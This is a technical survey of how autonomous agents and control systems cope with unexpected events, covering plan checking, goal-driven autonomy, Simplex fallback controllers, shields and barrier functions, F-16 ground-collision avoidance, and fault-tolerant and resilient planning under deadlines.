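Suppose the spacecraft can meet its goal with a picture of either of two asteroids, A or B. Turning to A takes 40 minutes and turning to B takes 60, so the planner chooses A. The agent then learns that one thruster is weak and that turning to A will take 50 minutes, while turning to B will still take 60. This surprise affects the plan directly, but the agent can ignore it because A is still quicker. If turning to A took 70 minutes, the plan would still work but would no longer be the best.

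Fritz and McIlraith simulated failures in standard planning problems and found that checking the plan was much faster than replanning. This is useful for an agent with limited computing power, but a faster average doesn't guarantee that the check will meet a deadline. The time it takes is bounded if the list of alternatives is, but a large search can leave a very long list. If an alternative now looks better, the agent has to resume the search, which could take any amount of time. For an agent in danger, it would be more sensible to check first that the current plan is still valid and look for a better one only if time allows.

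### Choosing a new goal

Regression holds the goal fixed, but sometimes a surprise is a reason to change the goal itself. CIRCA's planner could do this only by choosing from an ordered list of subgoals. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, describe an agent called ARTUE that forms new goals from its explanation of what has happened. Its cycle has four steps:

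1. **Expectation.** The planner produces a plan and predicts the states that should follow from it.
2. **Discrepancy.** The agent compares each prediction with what it observes.
3. **Explanation.** If they differ, it looks for a hidden fact or event that would account for the difference.
4. **New goal.** It uses rules supplied by its designers to decide whether the explanation calls for a new goal, and whether that goal should come before the present one.

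If a cargo ship took damage with no enemy in sight, an agent that only replanned might find another route to the same port. An agent that inferred that a hidden submarine caused the damage could form the goal of finding the submarine or warning other ships.

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on naval scenarios containing events its first plan did not allow for. The complete agent did better than versions that lacked parts of the cycle. This supports the case for explaining surprises before reacting to them, at least where a hidden cause makes the original goal a poor one. But the scenarios were built to include such causes, so the comparison does not show how often an agent would need a new goal elsewhere.

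ARTUE can detect any difference between its predictions and its observations, but it can explain only those whose causes its model can express. An unmodelled fault may leave it with no explanation, or with a wrong one that leads to an unsuitable goal. The cycle also has no time limit. Explaining a surprise and planning for a new goal are both open-ended searches, and the agent must finish the first before starting the second.

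### Directives in a 2026 successor

Aha later worked on an agent that keeps its goal and changes its plan. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) combine planning during execution with directives, rules that the agent must not break even to follow a user's order. They therefore call the agent "rebellious".

R-HTN uses a hierarchical task network (HTN), in which stored methods break a task into smaller ones until each is a single action. Its directives are tests, each of which returns true if a state breaks a particular rule. Before every action, R-HTN applies all the directives to the current state. If none returns true, it predicts the state that the action would produce and tests that too. If a directive returns true for either state, a repair procedure written for that task changes the list of tasks.

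In the main experiment, five simulated aircraft flew to separate destinations on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, avoiding ten hazardous "red zones" that could disappear and reappear elsewhere. The researchers compared three kinds of agent, with 100 runs for each rate at which the zones moved:

| Agent | Response to a red zone | Average destinations reached, out of five | Average violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
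| Compliant | Flies through it | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | Stops and waits for a new order | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | Goes round it | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The compliant agents did badly because each aircraft had only 38 points, and a step into, out of or within a red zone used 20, while any other step used one. Some adaptive agents also failed, either because a red zone covered their destination or because they ran out of points while going around one.

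The absence of violations is largely due to the rules of the simulation. A red zone could never appear on top of an aircraft, there was always a gap between zones, and every move had its intended result. Under those conditions, testing one step ahead is enough. The test covers the agent's own next action but not exogenous events, so it would not protect an aircraft from a storm that formed around it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that cannot retrace its steps would have to look further ahead, and that one whose actions have uncertain outcomes might have to reason about probabilities. If two directives return true at once, R-HTN picks one arbitrarily.

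R-HTN can detect anything someone has written as a directive, provided the agent can observe the relevant features. With ten directives, it runs at most 20 tests before each action, so the total testing time has an upper limit if each test's time does. Choosing a way round a red zone is also quick on a grid, because an aircraft has at most four neighbouring cells to compare. In general, however, the algorithm does not limit the time taken to make a repair or to break a task into actions, and the researchers left measuring computing time to future work.

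## Fallback controllers that take over in time, from 2001

The methods so far mostly look for particular surprises, such as a listed state, a failed component or a fact the plan depends on that is no longer true. Another approach is to monitor how close the system is to the point where nothing could save it, and to give control to a simple fallback controller just before it reaches that point. Neither the monitor nor the fallback needs to identify what went wrong.

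The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as described by Crenshaw (2008). An advanced controller, which may be a large program, a neural network or a person, normally runs the system. It performs well but is too complex to verify. The fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A decision module, which they must also check, monitors the advanced controller and switches to the fallback if the system is about to reach a state from which the fallback could not recover it.

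### Using a program nobody can verify

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and bubble sort, which is slow but can be proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer limits how long it can run, and a short verified check tests whether its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly. To meet a hard deadline, the timer must leave enough time for bubble sort's worst case.

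A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution tests only whether the fallback could still stabilise the system after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even a poor one.

His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight control programs. The normal one is new and complex. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal program should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable.

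Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out that running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against a design error, because every copy contains the error. Voting also obstructs upgrades. If only a minority of the computers have the new program, the others outvote it, and if a majority have it, a bug in it can bring down the system.

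Sha and colleagues demonstrated their alternative on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to the researchers, the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse. This was a fairer test of unforeseen faults than the CIRCA and Remote Agent tests, in which the researchers had chosen the faults themselves. But the bugs were all in the advanced controller's software, and the pendulum, its sensors and the fallback worked normally.

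The fallback also needs guaranteed processor time. In one method Sha and colleagues describe, it has a higher priority than the advanced controller, so a runaway program cannot delay it for long. The fallback and the decision module are then ordinary tasks with known periods and worst-case execution times, which a designer can schedule using Liu and Layland's rules.

### When the fallback must take over

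A system can still be undamaged when it is too late to prevent damage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, too fast for any brakes to stop it in time.

The decision module therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable region, R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R as a set of acceptable states from which the fallback can keep every future state within the same set. R depends on the fallback as well as the danger, so a car with better brakes has a larger R.

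Suppose the module makes a decision every T seconds. Between decisions, the advanced controller could send any command that the machinery can carry out. Write Reach(x, T) for all the states the system could enter from state x during that time. The switching rule is then:

keep the advanced controller only if every state in Reach(x, T) is in R; otherwise switch to the fallback

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in R when the module makes a decision. If the module keeps the advanced controller, the system will still be in R at the next decision, because every state it could reach by then is in R. If the module switches, the fallback starts from a state in R and keeps the system there. Either way, the system is in R at the next decision, and therefore at every later one. The proof doesn't depend on why the advanced controller might misbehave.

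Take a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so if it could take over instantly, it would need 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. In practice, the module makes a decision every 0.2 s, and the advanced controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime:

1. In 0.2 s the car travels 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 4.04 m.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.2 = 20.4 m/s.
3. From that speed, it needs 20.4² / (2 × 5) = 41.62 m to stop.

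The total is 45.66 m, so the fallback must take over at the first decision made when the car is less than about 45.7 m from the obstacle. At a steady 20 m/s, the car travels 4 m between decisions, so the fallback takes over at least 41.7 m from the obstacle, and the car stops in time.

The distance changes with what the module assumes:

| Assumption | Takeover distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Instant switching | 40.0 m |
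| Decision every 0.1 s, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| Decision every 0.2 s, car known to be coasting | 44.0 m |
| Decision every 0.2 s, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² | 45.7 m |
| The same, and the car coasts for 0.3 s before the brakes act | 51.8 m |

CIRCA-II's time-to-failure condition compared similar delays with the time left before a failure. Here the system makes that comparison continually as it runs, with a response already prepared.

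### Finding the recoverable region

A formula describes the region for a car moving in a straight line. An aircraft's region depends on its speed, height, attitude and many other quantities, and is much harder to calculate. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to calculate the region.

Engineers can compute the region in advance, which makes the check quick at run time. But the methods for this don't generally scale to complex systems, and they often produce a region much smaller than the true one.

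Alternatively, the computer can simulate the fallback controller from the present state. The state is recoverable if the simulated path avoids every danger and ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can remain safely. For example, a car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A simulation of fixed length can have a known worst-case execution time, unlike an open-ended search for a plan. However, its predictions become less accurate as the path gets longer, and checking only sample points could miss a danger between them.

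Simulation can even remove the need to verify the fallback. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's latest command and should keep the system safe. The decision module checks the whole sequence. If it passes, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest; otherwise, the system continues with the last sequence that passed. The system remains safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the check is correct.

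This resembles CIRCA-II's store of contingency plans, but the computer keeps updating the stored response to suit the present state, so it doesn't have to search a cache in an emergency. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews ways to build the switching rule and notes that such designs use the stored response if a check runs out of time. It concludes that the switching rule is still limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

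The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the advanced controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out machinery. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time, so that the system is stable before the advanced controller takes over again. Other systems wait for a person to reset them.

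### Shields and barrier functions

A program that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield to prevent this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe action.

One way to build a shield is to treat safety as a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. For example, a 100-litre water tank might have a valve that adds up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres,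 even though the tank would not overflow immediately.

The shield can respond quickly in every state in its model, but those responses must be computed in advance, which again raises Ginsberg's objection to the size of universal plans. A shield only has to rule out unsafe actions, not find a route to the goal, but it still needs a model of how the environment can behave.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for small grid worlds. In one test, the learner must cross slippery ground without falling into lava, and in another it must avoid an opponent. The software derives the model from the simulation, then computes the shield once, before training. The shield allows for the opponent's worst behaviour, so the learner doesn't have to get caught to learn how to avoid it. These tests suit the method because the derived model should match the simulation,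 whereas nobody can derive an exact model of a real runway this way.

Control barrier functions adjust commands gradually instead of switching controllers. Such a function, h, is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, the system may move towards the edge only more and more slowly. From the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to what the advanced controller wanted.

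For the car, let d be its distance from the obstacle, v its speed, b the maximum braking and u its acceleration. Then h = d − v²/2b, which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is −v − vu/b, so the condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, the limits at 20 m/s are:

| Distance from obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² |
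| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter begins to restrict the car earlier than Simplex would, but more gently. A larger γ delays the restrictions. The calculation assumes continuous correction, so a computer that updates its commands every 0.2 s still needs an extra margin. Hobbs and colleagues add that such filters generally need more computing power than a simple switch.

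### Runtime assurance for aircraft

Engineers now call Simplex and its relatives "runtime assurance". Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term to the idea in 2013, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. ASTM International published a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

To certify an aircraft system, aviation authorities normally want evidence that each component was developed to strict rules. Developers often can't provide this for a neural network or for software bought from another industry. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets a designer surround such a component with trusted parts that check its inputs, monitor its behaviour, switch control and carry out the recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts must meet the level of assurance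 that the untrusted component would otherwise have needed. The designer can then update the untrusted component with less recertification. ASTM warns designers not to use this approach to make up for a poor design.

The standard limits its guarantee to conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, if a drone's monitor works up to 3,000 m and its recovery manoeuvre works only above 50 m, the system covers heights from 50 to 3,000 m. ASTM makes no claim about safety outside that coverage and tells the designer not to use the system there.

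ASTM also requires the designer to account for the total time from reading a sensor to completing the recovery. This is stricter than CIRCA-II's condition, which covered only the time until the new plan started.

A safe outcome can include losing the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study of a cargo drone that would end its flight if it crossed a virtual boundary, to keep it away from populated areas. Losing the drone is acceptable because the requirement is to protect people on the ground.

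### Ground-collision avoidance on US fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 has operated in real emergencies. The pilot serves as the advanced controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and checks it against a terrain map with an added safety buffer. If the path would enter that buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

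In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on detecting that the pilot was unconscious, and the system would have responded the same way if he had been disoriented or distracted.

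Before the system entered service, the Air Force and NASA completed 141 hours of test flights with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

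For comparison, DefenceTalk cites 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents.

The saves are strong evidence that a fallback can work in real emergencies. They do not confirm the 98 per cent figure, because a count of successes leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. A fair comparison with the earlier period would also need the hours flown by aircraft with and without the system.

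The system remains in use. AFRL says the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining the F-16 version in March 2026.

### What a fallback must still know

A fallback can respond to a danger with an unforeseen cause, but only if the danger appears in something it measures. For example, a fallback could make the F-16 climb away instead of landing with its gear up, regardless of what had raised the gear, if the aircraft has a gear sensor and the safety rule includes "never touch down with the gear up". The fallback would need much the same information as CIRCA's imminent-failure check. Auto GCAS would not help, because it is designed to be off during landings, when an aircraft has to approach the ground.

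Wrong sensor readings can make the fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore must not act when it detects that a system it depends on has failed, but this leaves the pilot without protection. ASTM requires checks that readings are within range and consistent with known behaviour, but these checks will miss errors that look plausible. Learned anomaly detectors may detect other unusual inputs, but their reliability must be shown separately.

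The model of how the system moves must also be right. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the decision module still uses 5 m/s². In the worst case that the switching rule allows, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the designer had planned for the weaker braking, the fallback would have taken over at 56.1 m and stopped the car in time. In an accident like the one near Sioux City, a fallback that relied on the lost hydraulics would not work at all.

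*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become, and switches to a fallback controller that can tolerate some physical failures. This covers damage whose exact cause nobody listed in advance, but only within the range the fallback was designed for.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the operating system crashes, the fallback and the decision module may stop too. Sha suggested building the trusted part into hardware, where an operating-system fault could not affect it.

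Finally, the system needs a safe state to retreat to. A car can usually stop, but a circling aircraft is safe only while its fuel lasts, as CIRCA's simulated F-16 showed. Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in the safety rules for one of their example spacecraft. That spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit without using fuel, but an aircraft would need enough to stay in its holding pattern and then reach a runway.

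### Needless takeovers

Every allowance for delay, sensor error or weak brakes makes the fallback take over earlier. On a dry road, a driver could stop safely by braking 50 m from the obstacle, but a module that allows for wet roads would already have intervened at 56 m. The takeover itself may also be dangerous, for example if an aircraft suddenly pulls up while refuelling in flight.

One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system must not activate during refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off.

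To decide how late the fallback controller should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the researchers decided that a takeover does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. An aircraft losing 900 feet of height a second, as in the 2016 emergency, descends 1,350 feet in that time.

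Designers can postpone the takeover in other ways without giving up the guarantee. They can shorten the time between decisions, or check only the command that the advanced controller has sent instead of every command it could send. They can also give the fallback several manoeuvres, so that it can wait until only one still works. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine. Each extra manoeuvre adds computing time, which the designer must include in the delay.

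*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* proves that the advanced controller always keeps control if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the fallback always finds that way out, and the decision module always recognises it. A real fallback may miss a way out, and a real module may be unable to prove in time that it is safe. In either case the system remains safe, but it takes control from the advanced controller needlessly.

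## Fault-tolerant plans and replanning against the clock, from 2004

A fallback controller can keep an aircraft safe, but it usually abandons the goal of the flight. To protect the goal as well, some planning researchers build a plan in advance that still reaches it after a limited number of faults. Others plan only for what should happen and make a new plan if something else does. Replanning avoids most of the extra computing needed to prepare for faults, but the aircraft has to search for a new plan when it is already in trouble, instead of doing the work at the gate.

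### What a plan can guarantee

STRIPS gave every action a single outcome. If an action can have several, the agent needs to know what to do after each one. Researchers already distinguished weak, strong cyclic and strong plans when Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, added a fourth kind. An aircraft with its landing gear up can illustrate all four:

| Kind of plan | Guarantee | Example |
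|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one sequence of outcomes leads to the goal | Pull the gear lever and land |
| Strong cyclic | The goal stays reachable after every outcome, but the agent may have to repeat actions | Pull the lever, and if the gear stays up, go around and pull it again |
| Strong | Every sequence of outcomes leads to the goal in a limited number of steps | None exists if every way of lowering the gear can fail |
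| k-fault-tolerant | Every sequence with at most k faults leads to the goal in a limited number of steps | For k = 1, pull the lever, and if the gear stays up, release it by hand and land |

A strong cyclic plan is guaranteed to reach the goal only under a fairness assumption. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) defines this as assuming that, in the limit, each action will lead to each of its effects. A jammed lever violates the assumption because pulling it never lowers the gear. Even if the lever works half the time, the plan sets no latest time for landing, because the gear still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being up after ten attempts. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) notes that a plan that may revisit states cannot guarantee reaching the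 goal in a fixed number of steps. Such a plan therefore cannot guarantee meeting a hard deadline.

A strong or k-fault-tolerant plan has a longest possible execution. If that execution has six actions, each taking at most 20 seconds, the agent reaches its goal within two minutes, provided the plan's assumptions hold. But Jensen and colleagues measure executions in steps rather than seconds, and nothing in their model changes between the agent's actions. For an aircraft on final approach, a designer would also have to model the descent and show that no action comes too late.

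### Limiting the number of faults

Jensen and colleagues observe that no real action is certain to succeed, and that most failures are rare errors in actions that otherwise have one predictable result. A strong plan has to handle every combination of these errors, so often no such plan exists. Limiting the number of faults a plan must handle removes most of the combinations.

Suppose a plan has ten steps and each step either works or fails. With at most two faults, there is one pattern with no fault, ten with one fault and 45 with two, or 56 in all. The last column below assumes that each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others:

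| Faults the plan tolerates | Fault patterns | Chance of more faults than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 11 | 0.43% |
| 2 | 56 | 0.011% |
| Any number | 1,024 | 0 |

The same limits give a longer plan less protection. With 100 steps, more than one fault occurs in about 26 per cent of runs and more than two in about 8 per cent. The calculation also fails if faults share a cause. Jensen and colleagues compare a 1-fault-tolerant plan to an aircraft with two engines, which can survive the loss of either engine, but contaminated fuel could stop both.

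To build such a plan, the designer specifies each action's primary effect, which is its normal result, and its secondary effects, which are the results of possible failures. The planner then adds a fault counter to every state. Secondary effects raise the counter by one and can occur only while it is below k, while primary effects leave it unchanged. A strong plan in this enlarged model is a k-fault-tolerant plan for the original problem, so existing algorithms for strong plans can find it.

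The method therefore turns listed faults into planned-for states. It does not handle unlisted faults or listed faults with unexpected results, and just one of these can defeat a plan that tolerates five listed faults.

Jensen and colleagues point out that making an ordinary plan and then calling the planner once for each possible failure only checks whether that plan is 1-fault-tolerant. If the plan has ten actions and each can fail in three ways, the check would take 30 calls. If one failure has no recovery, the planner has to find a different main plan and start checking again.

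Their own algorithm for one fault builds the main plan and the recovery plan together, working backwards from the goal:

1. It looks for actions that lead to a state the main plan already covers.
2. It adds those whose possible failures all lead to states the recovery plan covers.
3. If no action qualifies, it extends the recovery plan by one step and tries again.
4. It stops when the main plan covers the starting state, or when the recovery plan can grow no further, which proves that no 1-fault-tolerant plan exists.

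This algorithm took about half as long as the general method in their tests on three systems, including Deep Space 1. They could include only two of the four faults from the original spacecraft experiment, because the electrical system lacked the redundancy to recover from the other two. Even one-fault tolerance is therefore demanding, and the guarantee did not cover the faults that the spacecraft was least able to survive.

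A model of a steel plant in Ghent had the same restriction. Steel could need three kinds of treatment. The machines for two of them had duplicates and could break down permanently in the model, but the only machine for the third could not. Only one of the four algorithms, which used estimates of distance to guide its search, performed well on this problem. A broken machine puts the plant in a state far from the normal course of the plan, and searching only near that course is a slow way to find a recovery.

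### Turning a branching plan into a sequence

Domshlak (2013) examined how hard these plans are to find, in a later paper with the same main title, *Fault Tolerant Planning*. Deciding whether a strong plan exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each action has only one normal result and there is a limit on faults, the question is no harder in the worst case than ordinary planning, where every action works. Ordinary planning is still hard, so the result does not provide a useful time limit for a planner in an emergency.

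Domshlak also proved that if every action has a normal result, the agent doesn't have to count faults while it follows the plan. Suppose a plan for up to three faults assigns different actions to the same state, depending on whether one or two faults have occurred. The action for one earlier fault must work even if two more follow, so it will also work if only one more can occur. The agent can therefore use that action in both cases and choose its actions from the current state alone. This makes the plan easier to run as test-action pairs.

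His main example is a robot that has to drive from place 1 to place 5 through places 3 and 4. It may get a flat tyre on either of the last two stretches, and there are spare tyres at places 2 and 3. In the plan for no faults, the robot drives straight through. In the plan for one fault, it picks up the spare at place 3. In the plan for two faults, it first fetches the spare from place 2, then returns and collects the other one on the way.

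Ordinary planners produce a single sequence of actions, whereas these plans branch. Domshlak's solution keeps a separate copy of the state for each number of faults. The planner always works on the unfinished copy with the most faults, then returns to the others. Take a robot with one spare tyre and one road to cross, where at most one attempt to move can fail and leave it in place with a flat:

1. Move in copy 0. The robot arrives in this copy, and copy 1 now represents the failed attempt.
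2. Change the tyre in copy 1.
3. Move in copy 1. This attempt must succeed, because the one permitted fault has already occurred.
4. Close copy 1, then copy 0, because the robot has reached its goal in both.

This sequence translates back into a branching plan: move, and if the tyre goes flat, change it and move again.

Domshlak tested the translation on 30 grids with ten spare tyres each and a time limit of ten minutes. The table shows how many problems each method settled, either by finding a plan or by proving that none exists:

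| Faults allowed | Planner for branching plans | Ordinary planner after translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 |

The translation clearly helps, but the times vary greatly. With two faults allowed, the ordinary planner settled some grids in a hundredth of a second, took over five minutes on another, and failed to finish on three. An agent could use this method to prepare a cache of plans before departure, but could not rely on it to replan in time after a fault.

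### Resilient plans

*Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to describe each failure separately. It assumes that any action may fail, that a failed action changes nothing, and that the agent can never use that action again. A K-resilient plan keeps the goal reachable after up to K such failures.

In one example, a traveller can reach the destination from place D by car, by train or through place F, but from F only by train. A traveller at D can therefore lose two connections and still arrive, while a traveller at F cannot lose any. The algorithm, RESPLAN, uses an ordinary planner to test states for this kind of resilience. For each action in a possible plan, it checks that the next state is resilient if the action works, and that the goal can still be reached without the action if it fails.

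Aineto and colleagues gave RESPLAN 136 problems and half an hour for each. It found plans for 85 of them at K = 1, 41 at K = 2, 21 at K = 3 and 9 at K = 4. The best of the other methods found 19, 3, 0 and 0. Jensen and colleagues' specialised algorithms could not solve even the smallest of these problems. Many of the problems have no resilient plan at higher values of K, and RESPLAN was often slow to prove this. All its plans for more than two failures were for the 30 problems that the researchers had designed to have more alternatives. The other 106 problems came from planning competitions.

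RESPLAN returns one sequence of actions and guarantees that a repair exists at each step. The agent may have to find that repair after the failure, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. An agent with hard deadlines would need to store the repairs along with the plan. The assumption that a failed action changes nothing is also optimistic for an aircraft, which keeps descending when its gear lever fails to work.

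Rovetta (2025) explains the motive for this research in a doctoral summary of the same title, *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*. Ordinary planners verify plans only in an abstract world, so they miss failures with external causes. RESPLAN works without information about those causes, but it requires information about what the agent can still do afterwards.

Other research uses probabilities in place of a fixed limit. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) makes the chance that a motor or other actuator fails depend on how much the robot has used it. The planner may then hold a critical actuator in reserve. Ten actuators, each either working or failed, have 1,024 possible combinations, so the planner reuses calculations between similar ones. The method still requires knowing in advance which actuators can fail, and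 a plan with a good chance of success doesn't provide a hard guarantee.

### Replanning from an optimistic model

FF-Replan does not prepare for faults. Yoon, Fern and Givan described it in 2007, after it had won the probabilistic part of the 2004 international planning competition. It removes the probabilities from the model, for example by assuming that each action has its most likely result, and gives the simplified problem to FF, a fast classical planner. The agent follows the plan until it reaches an unexpected state, then plans again from there.

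This works well when a bad outcome only causes delay. A robot that drops a block can pick it up again, so it gains little from planning for the drop. Little and Thiébaux objected in 2007 that such problems are a poor test of probabilistic planning. In other problems, a planner that ignores unlikely outcomes can lead the agent into a dead end that it could easily have avoided. They use "dead end" for a state from which no plan can reach the goal, which is worse than CIRCA's dead-end state, where only the current plan is inadequate.

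Domshlak's robot example shows that replanning can be quick and still start too late to help. If the replanner's plan assumes no flat tyres, it need not include picking up the spare at place 3. If a tyre then goes flat as the robot arrives at place 4, the robot cannot go on or go back, and no amount of computing will produce a new plan. One extra action, picking up the spare at place 3, would have kept the robot from getting stuck.

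A planner can reduce this risk by considering several possible worlds. Kiesel, Burns and colleagues, in *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, describe a rescue robot that does not know a building's layout or where the victims are. Before each action, it samples possible buildings that fit what it has observed. For each available action, it makes a plan in every sampled building and averages the plans' costs. It then takes the action with the lowest average, observes the result and starts again.

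The averages are too optimistic, because the planner is given the contents of each sampled building. Suppose a victim is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and checking a door takes a minute. The planner sends the robot straight to the right door in every sampled building and estimates one minute, but a real robot would need a minute and a half on average. A sample can also omit a rare danger. If one building in a hundred contains a particular trap, the chance of leaving it out is 72 per cent for a sample of 32 buildings and 8 per cent for a sample of 256.

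Kiesel and colleagues tested samples of 256 in 100 simulated buildings. The longest decision in each run took 2.7 seconds on average. The robot did better than a hand-written search routine when it had useful information about where victims were likely to be, but slightly worse when they were spread evenly. They also ran the planner on a physical robot with a hard deadline for returning to its starting point. It found at most one victim per run when given one minute, and up to three when given ten. These results are encouraging for a robot that can pause to plan, but they don't guarantee that it will meet hard deadlines.

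### Keeping a path to safety

Real-time heuristic search limits how much an agent computes before each action. The agent searches a fixed distance or number of states ahead, takes the most promising action and searches again from the new state. If each step of the search has a worst-case execution time, the whole decision does too. But a short search may miss a dead end just beyond its reach.

In 2018, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues proposed versions that also search for a path to safety. The designer supplies a test for states known to be safe, such as a robot standing still away from traffic. The agent divides its computing time between searching for the goal and searching for a path to one of these safe states. It enters a new state only if it has found such a path from that state. If it runs out of time, it follows the last such path it found.

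The reasoning is the same as for a fallback controller, except that a search finds the escape route. The method can give a hard guarantee of safety, but not of reaching the goal. The guarantee requires a path to safety at the start, a model that correctly predicts the result of each action, and a safe state where the agent can wait. Cserna and colleagues tested their methods in two simulated worlds, only one of which met these conditions, and reported good performance.

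### Planning while deadlines pass

Ordinary temporal planners account for the time actions take but ignore the time spent planning. Situated temporal planning, which Cashmore and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures deadlines from when planning begins. If a robot must deliver a part within ten minutes and the delivery takes six, the planner has four minutes to find a plan.

Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, explain how such a planner divides its time. For each partial plan, it estimates how much more computing the plan needs and the latest time at which the agent could start it. If work on the plan begins at time b and can use up to t units of computing, the chance of completing it in time is

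s = Σ m(x) × (1 − D(b + x)), for x from 0 to t

Here m(x) is the probability that the plan needs exactly x more units of computing, and D(b + x) is the probability that its deadline will have passed by then.

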